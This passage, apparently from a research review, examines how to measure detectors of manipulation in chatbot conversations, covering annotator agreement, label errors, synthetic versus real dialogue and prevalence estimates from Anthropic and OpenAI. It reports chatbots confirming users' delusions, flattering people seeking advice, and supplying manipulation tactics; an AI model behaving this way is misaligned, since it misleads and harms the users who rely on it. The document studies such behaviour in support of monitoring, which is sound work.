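Switching to another statistic doesn't solve the problem. Gwet's AC1, which the ChatbotManip researchers used, gives 0.98 for the 1,000 dialogues. But two annotators who each marked a random 1.25% of them would also score about 0.97. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that AC1 can be positive even when annotators choose independently, and recommends looking at agreement on positive and negative cases separately for each label. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives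 the formula:

positive agreement = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

*a* is the number of cases that both annotators mark, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them marks. In the example, the agreement is 10 / 25, or 40%, while the corresponding figure for harmless dialogues is 99%.

Pooling techniques can similarly hide disagreement about some of them. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), two experts labelled persuasion techniques in 53 chatbot replies. Kappa was 0.847 when the researchers pooled all the decisions but 0.597 when they gave each technique equal weight, probably because the experts agreed less on some of the rarer techniques.

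Small numbers make all these statistics unstable. If the annotators had agreed that three of the disputed dialogues were manipulative, for 8 shared positives, kappa would have been about 0.57. Researchers get steadier figures by collecting more manipulative examples, but those figures then describe a different mix of dialogues. The moderate kappas of MentalManip and MultiManip come from sets that are at least half manipulative, so they don't predict how well the same annotators would agree on a monitor's ordinary traffic.

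### What wrong labels do to a measured false-positive rate

Mistakes in the labels can look like mistakes by the detector. Suppose a test set has 1,000 conversations, half of them manipulative, and the detector has 90% recall and a true false-positive rate of 1%. It wrongly flags 5 of the 500 harmless conversations. If the annotators missed 30% of the manipulative conversations, they labelled 150 of them harmless. The detector correctly flags 135 of those 150, but each is counted as a false alarm. The researchers record 140 false alarms among the 650 conversations labelled harmless, a false-positive rate of 21.5%.

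In general, if annotators miss a share *m* of manipulative conversations and make no other mistakes,

measured false-positive rate = ((1 − *p*) × *F* + *p* × *m* × *R*) / ((1 − *p*) + *p* × *m*)

where *p* is the prevalence, *F* the true false-positive rate and *R* the recall. The distortion grows with prevalence, so it is worst in the corpora that researchers have filled with manipulation. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same relationship in medicine, where an imperfect reference test makes a new test look less specific as the disease becomes more common.

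The opposite mistake, labelling harmless conversations manipulative, distorts test results when manipulation is rare. The mislabelled conversations then far outnumber the real cases, so a detector that correctly leaves them unflagged seems to miss nearly all the manipulation.

| Prevalence | Measured false-positive rate if annotators miss 30% of manipulation | Measured recall if annotators mislabel 1% of harmless conversations |
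|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.5% | 89% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 83% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 1.03% | 9% |

*The detector's true false-positive rate is 1% and its true recall 90% throughout. Its errors are independent of the annotators'.*

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* found a similar drop in simulations. When the labels were imperfect and one class was very rare, a classifier with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate could score near zero on a standard summary measure, and its users might wrongly abandon it.

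Some of the high false-positive rates in the literature may be partly due to labellers missing manipulative dialogues. The detector built for LegalCon appeared to flag about 41% of harmless dialogues. If the labellers had missed a tenth of the manipulative ones, the true rate would be about 34%, which is still far too high for a monitor.

The bias can also run the other way. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the direction depends on whether the test and the reference standard tend to err on the same patients. A detector trained on one team's labels will probably miss the same kinds of manipulation the team misses. If both overlook a polite recruiter who is trying to get someone's date of birth, the evaluation counts the detector's miss as a correct result.

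Reviewers can partly correct the labels with little effort by rereading the supposed false alarms, because most of the manipulation that annotators missed will be among them. In the example above, they would need to reread only 140 conversations. But a check limited to alarms can only improve the detector's score, and it never finds the cases that both the annotators and the detector missed. Reviewers should therefore also reread a random sample of conversations that raised no alarm.

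### What the remedies cost

Written rules and practice rounds can raise agreement quickly. In *SafeTalkCoach*, Tabarsi, Li and colleagues (2026) checked simulated conversations between parents and teenagers about sexual health for six mistakes, such as giving too much information. Two of the researchers independently labelled 12 dialogues and reached a kappa of 0.28. They then discussed their differences, wrote a definition of each mistake, labelled another 12 dialogues and reached 0.70. However, the samples are tiny, the labels don't concern manipulation, and the researchers were applying definitions they had written themselves, which people are most likely to apply the same way.

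Agreement doesn't always improve steadily with training. Na, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, trained two annotators to recognise levels of psychological defence, such as denial, in emotional support chats. Over four rounds of ten dialogues, kappa fell from 0.496 to 0.426, then rose to 0.642 and 0.667. It was 0.639 on the full corpus, but by then both annotators were seeing suggestions from the same language model, which may have made their answers more alike. The suggestions cut the time per task by 22.4%.

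The Polish annotators gained almost nothing from about 175 texts of practice. Their one calibration session had deliberately avoided discussing examples, so arguing over particular cases may matter more than experience. Doing this requires several meetings and a codebook with rules that settle disputed cases. If the codebook defines every appeal to guilt as manipulative, annotators can agree perfectly about a parent who asks a child to phone home more often, even though the label may be wrong.

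In adjudication, someone senior decides the disputed cases. For IMPACTeen, a psychologist chose the techniques for the 84 texts where no three annotators agreed on one. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) used two annotators for every document and a curator for each language who corrected their work. All were native speakers with experience of linguistic annotation, and such people are expensive and hard to find. Adjudication also produces a label even when a conversation has no clear answer. The experts in the Polish study changed many of their choices within a month, so another adjudicator, or the same one later, might well have decided differently.

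Developers can record how annotators split instead of reducing their votes to a yes or no. If three of five annotators see manipulation, the conversation gets a soft label of 0.6. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) extends this to several labels at once and to ratings of intensity. According to *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, recent studies have consistently found that training on the full distribution works better than training on the majority label. Soft labels also make the data less sensitive to which annotators happen to be recruited. If 40% of people would call a conversation manipulative, a random panel of five would have a majority for manipulation 32% of the time.

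Soft labels require several annotators for every conversation. At about six minutes a text, IMPACTeen's 5,100 sets of answers would have taken some 500 hours. Five votes are also a coarse measure, and they include careless mistakes as well as real differences of opinion. Markiewicz and colleagues found that models performed much worse when two votes out of five were enough for a label than when a label required a majority. But the votes make it possible to score models separately on items where annotators agree and items where they don't, as *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) does. This would stop a good result on obvious cases from hiding a poor one on disputed cases.

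Grading severity is a way to get more detail from each annotator instead of adding more annotators. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated manipulation in 17 conversations from 1 to 5. They gave the same grade only 35% of the time, but alpha was 0.61 because it counts a 3 and a 4 as near agreement. Yes-or-no labels would not have shown how close the ratings were. Grades also let reviewers start with the worst cases.

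People use scales differently, as CogManip's annotators did, and their agreement also depends on what they are grading. In IMPACTeen, agreement was lowest, at 0.143, for the seriousness of consequences. Training annotators on shared examples of each grade should help, but it takes time and revives the arguments about where to draw the lines. Without that training, whether an alarm set at 3 out of 5 goes off depends on whose grades the detector learned from.

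## Whether detectors built on constructed dialogue work on real conversation

Few of the conversations in these corpora took place between a real manipulator and a real target. Screenwriters wrote some, decoys took part in others, and language models generated most of the recent ones. Defenders of constructed dialogue say researchers have little choice, because real manipulation is private and rare, and provoking it would harm people. The security company that supplied the conversations for *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* had access to real fraud-investigation calls, but privacy and data-sharing rules stopped it from sharing them, so it generated imitations.

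Critics reply that a detector learns whatever separates the manipulative examples from the harmless ones, which may only reflect how the examples were made. *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection* concedes that its generated messages may not capture the language of real scams, particularly the emotions of elderly victims.

Constructed dialogue may be good enough for training a detector but still be a poor guide to its error rates on real conversation. A developer who trains on generated conversations can find out whether the training worked only by testing on real ones. Many of the error rates reported so far come from tests on generated conversations.

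### Prevalence shift and other shifts

A test set can differ from real traffic in how common manipulation is, or in what the conversations are like. If only the prevalence differs, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and only precision has to be recalculated. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* describes a detector that flagged 126 of the 128 scams and 4 of the 150 harmless conversations in the paper's benchmark, ConScamBench-278. Its precision there was 97%, but it would be about 3.6% if one conversation in 1,000 were a scam.

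Scores need the same correction. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of manipulation, or odds of 9 to 1, on a test set that is half manipulative. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%.

If the conversations themselves differ, recall and the false-positive rate change too, and no formula can predict the new values from the old ones. The false-positive rate is an average over the kinds of harmless conversation in the traffic:

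false-positive rate = *w*₁ × *F*₁ + *w*₂ × *F*₂ + …

Each *w* is one kind's share of harmless conversations, and each *F* is the false-positive rate for that kind. ConScamBench-278 has 135 harmless dialogues from public collections and 15 that the researchers wrote to resemble scams. They attribute all four false alarms to those 15, so the false-positive rates are 0 out of 135 for the ordinary dialogues and 4 out of 15, or 27%, for the scam-like ones. The overall rate of 2.7% holds only if one harmless conversation in ten looks like a scam. If one in 100 did, the rate would be nearer 0.3%. Even that may be too low, because the true rate for ordinary dialogues could still be about 2% despite no false alarms in 135.

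### What each kind of construction hides

| How the corpus differs from real traffic | Error it hides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's style gives the label away | Both | The detector recognises the generator and has learned little about manipulation |
| Harmless examples are too easy | False alarms | Nothing harmless in the test looks suspicious |
| Half the examples are manipulative | False alarms | The rates are right, but precision looks far too high |
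| Dialogues are short | Mostly missed cases | Real evidence may be hundreds of messages apart |
| One language or culture | Both | Pressure takes unfamiliar forms, and ordinary manners elsewhere may look like pressure |
| Text instead of speech | Either, depending on the detector | Tone can carry a threat or make an innocent line sound like one |
| Manipulators don't adapt | Missed cases | Real ones change their wording to avoid detection |

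The first problem is worst when people wrote the harmless conversations and a language model wrote the manipulative ones, because the detector then only has to tell human writing from machine writing. This is often possible. In *SPADE* (2025), a study of detecting AI-written dialogue, one simple classifier reached an F1 of 0.73 on a collection it had not seen in training. Kumarage and colleagues removed this shortcut by using one generator for both classes, deleting the malicious goal from the attacker's prompt to produce the harmless conversations. Subtler shortcuts may remain, such as a model's habitual way of asking for bank details.

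A detector's perfect score should raise suspicion about the dataset. In *AI-in-the-Loop*, Llama Guard 2, a safety model from Meta, made no mistakes on one collection of scam dialogues, probably because the collection was too easy. Developers can look for shortcuts by checking whether an irrelevant feature predicts the label. In ConScamBench-278, the typical scam has 14 turns and the typical harmless conversation has 8, so a detector could do fairly well by counting turns. The researchers compared conversations of similar length to test this. Among those with at most eight turns, the detector being tested caught 96% of scams and flagged 3% of harmless conversations, so length can't explain most of its success.

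Two classifiers that used only part of the conversation found a smaller share of scams when the dialogues were longer. LoveFraud02 contains 83 conversations between a researcher and real romance scammers, with a median of 469 turns. A classifier that used only the last six messages found 61% of the scams in the shorter dialogues of ConScamBench-278 but 48% of those in LoveFraud02. One that judged each message separately found 25% and 7%, respectively. The full system, which keeps a running summary of the conversation, found all 83 scams in LoveFraud02.

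LoveFraud02 has no harmless conversations, so it can't be used to measure how many false alarms the full system would raise in long chats. The system checks a calm conversation every five messages, or about 94 times in 469 turns, and each check could raise a false alarm.

Unlike the other problems, adaptation continues after the detector is in use. Recall may fall while the false-positive rate holds steady, because honest people don't rewrite their messages to get past a detector. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, trained classifiers to grade the danger in four-message extracts from grooming chats. The classifiers often graded dangerous extracts too low when the groomer avoided explicit language and used misspellings, abbreviations or emojis.

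Their results are also relevant to the decoys in PAN-2012. The overall F1 of their BERT-based classifiers was 0.70 for chats with police officers, 0.68 for chats with real victims and 0.59 for chats with decoys. They trained a separate classifier for each group, so these figures don't show how well a detector trained on decoy chats would work on chats with real children. There is still reason to expect it to perform differently on them. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of grooming research, reports that groomers assess risk, arrange meetings and control the conversation differently with real adolescents than with adults posing as them.

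### The same dialogues as audio

*Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes when people hear a conversation instead of reading it. It introduces SpeechMentalManip, in which synthetic voices read MentalManip's film dialogues aloud. Each speaker keeps one of six voices throughout a dialogue, with pauses of a fifth of a second between lines.

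Given four worked examples, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts audio, detected 87 of 250 manipulative clips (34.8% recall) and flagged 16 of 90 harmless ones (a 17.8% false-positive rate). Its recall was about twice its false-positive rate, roughly the same ratio as for the detectors that read film and courtroom transcripts. This result is worse than theirs, because a detector that flags so few dialogues should have a higher ratio.

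Chen and colleagues say recall is markedly lower on speech than on text, but the text results come from earlier studies of other models. They didn't run Qwen on the transcripts, so some of the gap may be due to the difference in models. Their choice of model also affected which kind of error they found, missed manipulation or false alarms. In pilot runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and another audio model often flagged harmless clips, apparently because the voices sounded agitated, and the researchers left both out of the main test.

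The comparison between human listeners and readers is more direct. Student volunteers relabelled 100 of the dialogues, half of which were originally labelled manipulative. Those who read the text matched the original label 72% of the time, and those who listened matched it 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the extra disagreement was over dialogues originally labelled harmless. Readers called 9 of these 50 manipulative, and listeners called 22. The number of manipulative dialogues judged harmless rose only from 19 among readers to 22 among listeners.

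The original annotators worked from text, so a listener who disagreed with them may have heard a real cue in the voice. The disagreement may also arise because synthetic voices deliver a threat too flatly or an innocent line too sternly. Either way, a developer can't assume that error rates measured on transcripts will hold for phone calls.

### Training on one corpus and testing on another

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ConVAWG*, made one of the most careful attempts at realistic generated dialogue. Their subject is violence against women and girls, which includes stalking and coercive control. They generated 6,171 dialogues in 200 scenarios with GPT-5.2, in four stages:

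1. The program takes a short description of a victim, retrieves similar cases from 410 official UK reviews of domestic homicides, and writes an outline that fits British crime statistics and legal definitions.
2. It turns the outline into a timeline of events, each with an escalation level from 0 (normal interaction) to 4 (severe threats or violence).
3. Language models play the people involved and write the messages they would exchange around each event.
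4. A further step makes some of the abuser's messages more hostile, by an amount that depends on the escalation level.

Six women rated the ConVAWG dialogues an average of 4.62 out of 5. On a smaller set of ten scenarios, ConVAWG also scored 4.62, while dialogues that GPT-5.2 wrote without the four stages scored 4.28. The "scenario realism" rating of 4.57 measures how well a dialogue fits its outline, so the "humanlikeness" rating of 4.59 is closer to realism in the ordinary sense. The raters had no genuine abusive conversations for comparison, so the ratings show that readers find the dialogues plausible but don't test whether a detector would treat them like real ones.

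Lyu and colleagues also trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on MentalManip and tested it on ConVAWG. Its AUC was 0.81 on MentalManip's test dialogues and 0.90 on ConVAWG. They take the higher score as evidence that ConVAWG is realistic, but ConVAWG may simply be easier, since the program made much of the abuse explicit. The detector flagged at least 94% of dialogues at levels 2 to 4, but also 37% at level 0 and 56% at level 1, where control is only beginning to emerge. It still ranked dialogues well on ConVAWG, but at this threshold it would raise far too many alarms.

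Training on the generated dialogues barely improved detection in the film dialogues. When the researchers had only 500 MentalManip examples to train on, training on ConVAWG first raised F1 on ConVAWG's test set from 0.79 to 0.96. On MentalManip's test set, F1 rose only from 0.67 to 0.69, and AUC didn't improve. The researchers call MentalManip "real" data because people wrote it, but those people were screenwriters, so neither test set contains natural conversation.

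In a third test, researchers trained models on the artificial dialogue in ConVAWG to predict how far the next conversation between abuser and victim would escalate, then used them to predict which real online disputes would end in a personal attack. The best AUC was 0.64 on Wikipedia discussion pages and 0.56 on ChangeMyView. Both are better than guessing, but not by enough to be useful. The task changed along with the data, from months of private abuse to a public quarrel between strangers, so artificial dialogue may not be the main cause of the poor result.

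Studies of related tasks also found that performance fell on new material. In *DialogPII* (2026), models trained on generated dialogues to find personal information did worse on ten real phone calls. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) attributes part of this problem to models learning one website's vocabulary. Giving the model labels for what each message does, such as asking a question, made its predictions carry over better. Transfer can also work in only one direction, as it did between Eder's scam-baiting corpus and an older one.

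Constructed data can also make a detector look worse than it is. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested the same language models on real and synthetic Chinese phone calls. Recall was at least 98% on both. For ERNIE 3.5, a Chinese model, the reported figures imply a false-positive rate of about 6% on real calls and 41% on synthetic ones. Neither rate safely predicts what a telephone company would see, because the harmless synthetic calls deliberately included suspicious words and the real calls came from public video sites, where people may post unusually clear examples.

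### Building hard negatives

When a test makes a detector look better or worse than it is, the cause is often the choice of harmless examples. A good hard negative is a harmless dialogue that differs from an attack only in what makes the attack manipulative. A developer can start from a dishonest sales call and change the facts, so that the discount really does end on Friday and the seller explains the fees. The transcript must contain some evidence of the change, such as the customer checking the date on the shop's website. Otherwise the detector has to learn two different labels for the same words.

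Justified warnings need the same treatment. *SCRIPTMIND* describes a lawful police call that a Korean language model labelled a scam. After training on both scams and harmless calls, the model labelled it correctly. In a more realistic version of the call, the officer might invite the listener to hang up and call the station on its published number.

Crisis counselling dialogues are harder to write, because a counsellor may speak urgently about danger, ask for a promise and ask where the caller is, as a manipulator might. The counsellor usually tries to involve friends or doctors, while an abuser tries to keep them away. Experienced counsellors should check these dialogues, because a writer who has never heard a crisis call may make the counsellor too gentle and the example too easy for a detector to classify.

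People who ask a chatbot for help against a manipulator often paste in the manipulator's messages, so their text contains guilt trips and threats even though they are the target. Lyu and colleagues used conversations between victims and people supporting them as hard negatives. Detectors need similar examples that include quoted messages, with labels that identify whose behaviour is being described.

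Fiction raises a similar problem, since a user may ask a chatbot to write a con artist's speech or play a jealous lover. The developer should pair these requests with cases in which the role-play is a cover for manipulation, such as a companion character who uses the story to keep the user from logging off. If the training data contains only harmless fiction, a detector could learn to treat anything that looks like a story as harmless.

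ConScamBench-278 has a companion set of 76 harmless chats written to begin the way scams do, with a wrong number, a recruiter's message or a relative who needs money. The chats contain no links, phone numbers or brand names, so the detector had to judge the conversation itself. It flagged five of the chats, or 6.6%, including two of the ten that began with a wrong number. Some alarms came before the chat had reached its harmless explanation.

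They call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for false alarms in use. But with so few chats, the 95% confidence interval extends to 14.5%, and real conversations may be more unusual than the ones they wrote. Besides better wording analysis, checks against outside sources may help reduce false alarms. On the main benchmark, removing the component that checks a sender's contact details against such sources raised the false-positive rate from 2.7% to 6.7% without changing recall.

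Hard negatives show where a detector fails, but an operator can measure its overall false-positive rate on real traffic, often without labelling any conversations. When nearly all conversations are harmless, the share that the detector flags is close to its false-positive rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative and the detector flags 2% of all conversations, its false-positive rate must be between 1.9% and 2.0%. The operator can't measure recall this way, because that requires finding the manipulation that the detector missed. Constructed dialogue is therefore much harder to replace for estimating missed cases than for estimating false alarms.

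## How common manipulation is in deployed AI systems

A detector's precision depends on how common manipulation is in the traffic it monitors. The rate can't be estimated from the corpora, because their makers decided how many manipulative conversations to include. Even in PAN-2012, where predators are rare, the makers chose that proportion. Finding the real rate requires sampling ordinary conversations and counting the manipulative ones, and usually only the AI companies have the logs.

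Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how often a chatbot might distort a user's beliefs or choices, how many users show signs of psychosis or emotional dependence, and how often a chatbot flatters people who ask for advice. These figures relate to manipulation but don't measure it directly.

Collections of harmful cases can't show how common manipulation is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analyses 185 reports from chatbot users and people who knew them. Delusions were present in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,000 messages from just 19 users. People come forward for such studies because something went wrong, so there is no count of ordinary conversations from which to calculate a rate.

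### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for what they call disempowerment. In their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for it, in three forms:

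- reality distortion, as when the chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot
- value judgement distortion, as when a user lets the chatbot decide whether a partner is a bad person
- action distortion, as when the chatbot scripts every message a user sends to a romantic interest

A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations of little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the original set. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe for each form of distortion. If a rating was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had been "actualized", such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. To protect privacy, no person read the transcripts.

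| Form of distortion | Severe potential | Actualized |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | About 0.05% (1 in 2,100) | None found |
| Action | About 0.02% (1 in 6,000) | 0.018% |

*Shares of all sampled conversations. Actualized cases include some with only moderate potential.*

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Software made up roughly 40% of the sample, which lowered the overall rate.

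Differences in prevalence matter when setting an alarm threshold. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of only 1.8% when the prevalence is one in 1,000, but 61% when it is 8%. The same detector could therefore be useful in a relationship-advice app but too imprecise to use in a coding assistant.

### Why disempowerment is not the same as manipulation

In its summary of the study, Anthropic says that users "are not being passively manipulated". They ask Claude what to do or whether they are right, and Claude obliges. Reality distortion most often occurred through sycophancy. For example, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED".

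Whether sycophancy counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Kran and colleagues list it among their dark patterns, and constant agreement can weaken someone's judgement. But Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, and it is hard to say whether a chatbot's excessive agreement is deliberate.

Some conversations in the study are even further from manipulation. In one group rated moderate for action distortion, users asked the AI to write complete news articles for them to publish online. They were delegating their writing, and any harm would probably be to their readers.

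The study could also miss real manipulation. A companion chatbot that makes a user feel guilty about logging off might not distort a belief or take over an important decision. The study also mostly excludes people who use Claude to manipulate others, because the screening model was told to discard conversations with malicious users, though some of these conversations seem to have remained. In one group, Claude wrote romantic messages and suggested "psychological manipulation tactics". The study counts the sender as disempowered, although the recipient was the one being manipulated.

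The 0.076% figure is the rate of a related problem, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how common manipulation is. It is useful mainly as a rough guide to how rare such problems might be.

### Users often approve

Sharma and colleagues also applied their classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three forms of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

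Users rated conversations below average when the transcript showed actualized action distortion, which often involved regret. Ratings stayed above average for actualized reality distortion, in which users had adopted a false belief and acted on it.

This makes user feedback a poor label for manipulation. A detector trained to treat a thumbs down as a warning sign would learn to pass many of the conversations in which users didn't notice they had been misled. The evidence is limited because people who leave ratings aren't typical users, and because a rating covers the whole conversation, so someone might approve of the advice on their CV and ignore the rest.

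The rated conversations also suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or the people who leave feedback may have changed. Either way, an operator can't measure prevalence once and assume it will stay the same.

### Testing the 0.076% figure

A rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 110,233 conversations. If it had wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 false cases, nearly the whole total. The false-positive rate across all the traffic would then be 0.07%, far lower than the rates of most detectors tested on manipulative dialogue.

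The validation was too small to rule this out. One person labelled 50 conversations for the three forms of distortion and four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

Rating errors of one level can greatly distort a count of severe cases, though they matter little for a study of broad patterns. Anthropic's chart shows moderate reality distortion in about one conversation in 245, or roughly 6,100 in the sample. If a tenth of the conversations that deserved a moderate rating had been rated severe, they would make up more than half of the 1,140 conversations counted as severe. Some severe cases were probably rated too low as well, but there are fewer severe cases to misrate.

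A simple calculation called the rule of three shows how little 50 conversations can establish about rare errors. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is *p*. The chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 / *n*

A classifier that made no errors on 50 harmless conversations could have an error rate of up to 6%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 harmless conversations without an error, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000. The researchers had fewer than 50 harmless conversations because they had deliberately included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe.

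Sharma and colleagues argue that false positives are few, but only for the classifiers that look for actualized distortion, which they had refined on a handful of real examples. They reason that if these classifiers were prone to false alarms, scanning the larger dataset would have turned up many spurious cases.

A classifier that flags 0.048% of conversations can't have a false-positive rate much above 0.048%. But when true cases are this rare, even a lower false-positive rate could account for most of the roughly 720 conversations flagged for actualized reality distortion.

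The descriptions of the flagged conversations are better evidence that many cases are real. A language model grouped similar conversations and summarised each group. One summary covers about 50 cases in which users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, told Claude things like "you've opened my eyes", and sometimes ended relationships. Random errors would be unlikely to form such a coherent group.

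The summaries also show that some conversations were flagged by mistake. Among 539 conversations flagged because the user treated Claude as an authority, the second most common pattern was the reverse: users required Claude to call them "Master" or act as their servant. The researchers noticed that the summaries themselves didn't always match the conversations. The true rate of severe reality distortion is probably well above zero, but it could easily be half the published figure.

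Missed cases, unlike false positives, make the estimate too low. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the screening model discarded about 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on any question. Correcting for a similar loss would raise the estimate from 0.076% to about 0.086%, a much smaller change than false positives could cause. The loss may be different in ordinary traffic, since the screening model let through about 22% of the rated conversations but only 7% of the main sample.

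The researchers also analyzed each conversation separately, so they would have missed a belief that formed over several weeks of chats. They describe their rates of actualized distortion as probable lower bounds, since users often feel regret without expressing it in the chat. That description is reasonable only if false positives are as rare as they believe.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress or reliance among ChatGPT's users.

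| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

*The categories overlap. For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs only, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.*

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If the low rates from October 2025 still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million would show heightened attachment.

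These estimates describe the user's state, not the chatbot's behavior. A person in a manic episode may get a careful, honest answer, and someone can become attached to a chatbot that never manipulates them. OpenAI also reported that an update had cut the rate of undesired replies in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it gave no starting rate, so the reduction doesn't show what share of conversations included a bad response from ChatGPT.

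OpenAI warns that, because the conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the results significantly. Like Axelsson, it compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and it accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. The announcement doesn't give the recall or false-positive rate of the system behind the estimates, so outsiders can't correct the estimates for its errors.

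Errors are harder to judge when a system flags messages but reports the share of users. Suppose someone sends 50 messages a week, and the system counts that person as soon as it flags one message. If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.0014% per message would flag 0.07% of healthy users, the same as OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counts users this way.

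The announcement also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether the model's replies were desirable. They weren't judging which users were in distress, so their agreement rate doesn't validate the prevalence estimates. It does show that experts often differ over what a chatbot should say. If they had called half the replies desirable, this rate would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54.

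### Newer figures on flattery and advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to measuring the chatbot's own behaviour. The researchers sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, each from a different user. In about 38,000 of these (6%), people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, with higher rates in those about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%).

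Nine per cent of 6% is about 0.5% of the conversations kept, or roughly one in 190. That is seven times the rate of severe reality distortion in the earlier study, but the standard for sycophancy is much lower. It includes agreeing too readily that someone should quit their job, which is much less serious than confirming a delusion.

False positives matter less here because the behaviour is more common. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of the honest guidance conversations, the 9% figure would be about one percentage point too high. The error could be larger, since people checked only a small number of the grader's verdicts.

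Sycophancy appeared in 18% of guidance conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback. Anthropic used this finding to create training scenarios for later models. In a deliberately difficult test on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Many other things changed between the two models, so the new training may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, a prevalence estimate can go out of date when the operator changes the model.

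Anthropic's estimate may not apply to another company's chatbot either. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on an unreleased OpenAI document. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those, or about 7% of all conversations, concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. In Anthropic's sample, only about 0.7% of conversations sought guidance about relationships. The two companies may define advice differently, but a gap this large suggests that ChatGPT could have a higher overall rate of harmful advice even if it handled each conversation as well as Claude.

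### Sampling for rare events

An operator that wants its own estimate could have reviewers read randomly chosen conversations, but they would find very few cases. If 1,000 of one million conversations are manipulative, a random sample of 2,000 will contain two on average, and about one sample in seven will contain none.

A model can help reviewers find more manipulative conversations for the same amount of reading, while the reviewers still decide the labels. Suppose it gives each of a million conversations a risk score, and the 10,000 with the highest scores include 800 of the 1,000 manipulative ones. The reviewers read 1,000 conversations from this group and 1,000 from the other 990,000. They should find about 80 cases in the high-scoring group. Since they read a tenth of that group, they multiply by ten to estimate that it contains 800.

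In general, reviewers weight each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated prevalence = Σ(*y* / *p*) / Σ(1 / *p*)

Here *y* is 1 if the reviewers judge the conversation manipulative and 0 if they don't, *p* is the conversation's chance of selection on each draw, and the sums run over the conversations sampled. The weights correct for sampling high-scoring conversations more often, so a poor scoring model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't push it systematically up or down.

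Weighted sampling measures manipulation much less accurately in the low-scoring group than in the high-scoring group. The low-scoring group has 990,000 conversations, of which 200 are manipulative. Reviewers who read a random 1,000 of the 990,000 would find no manipulation about 82% of the time. By the rule of three, the group could then still contain almost 3,000 cases. If the reviewers found one case, it would count as 990 and roughly double the estimate.

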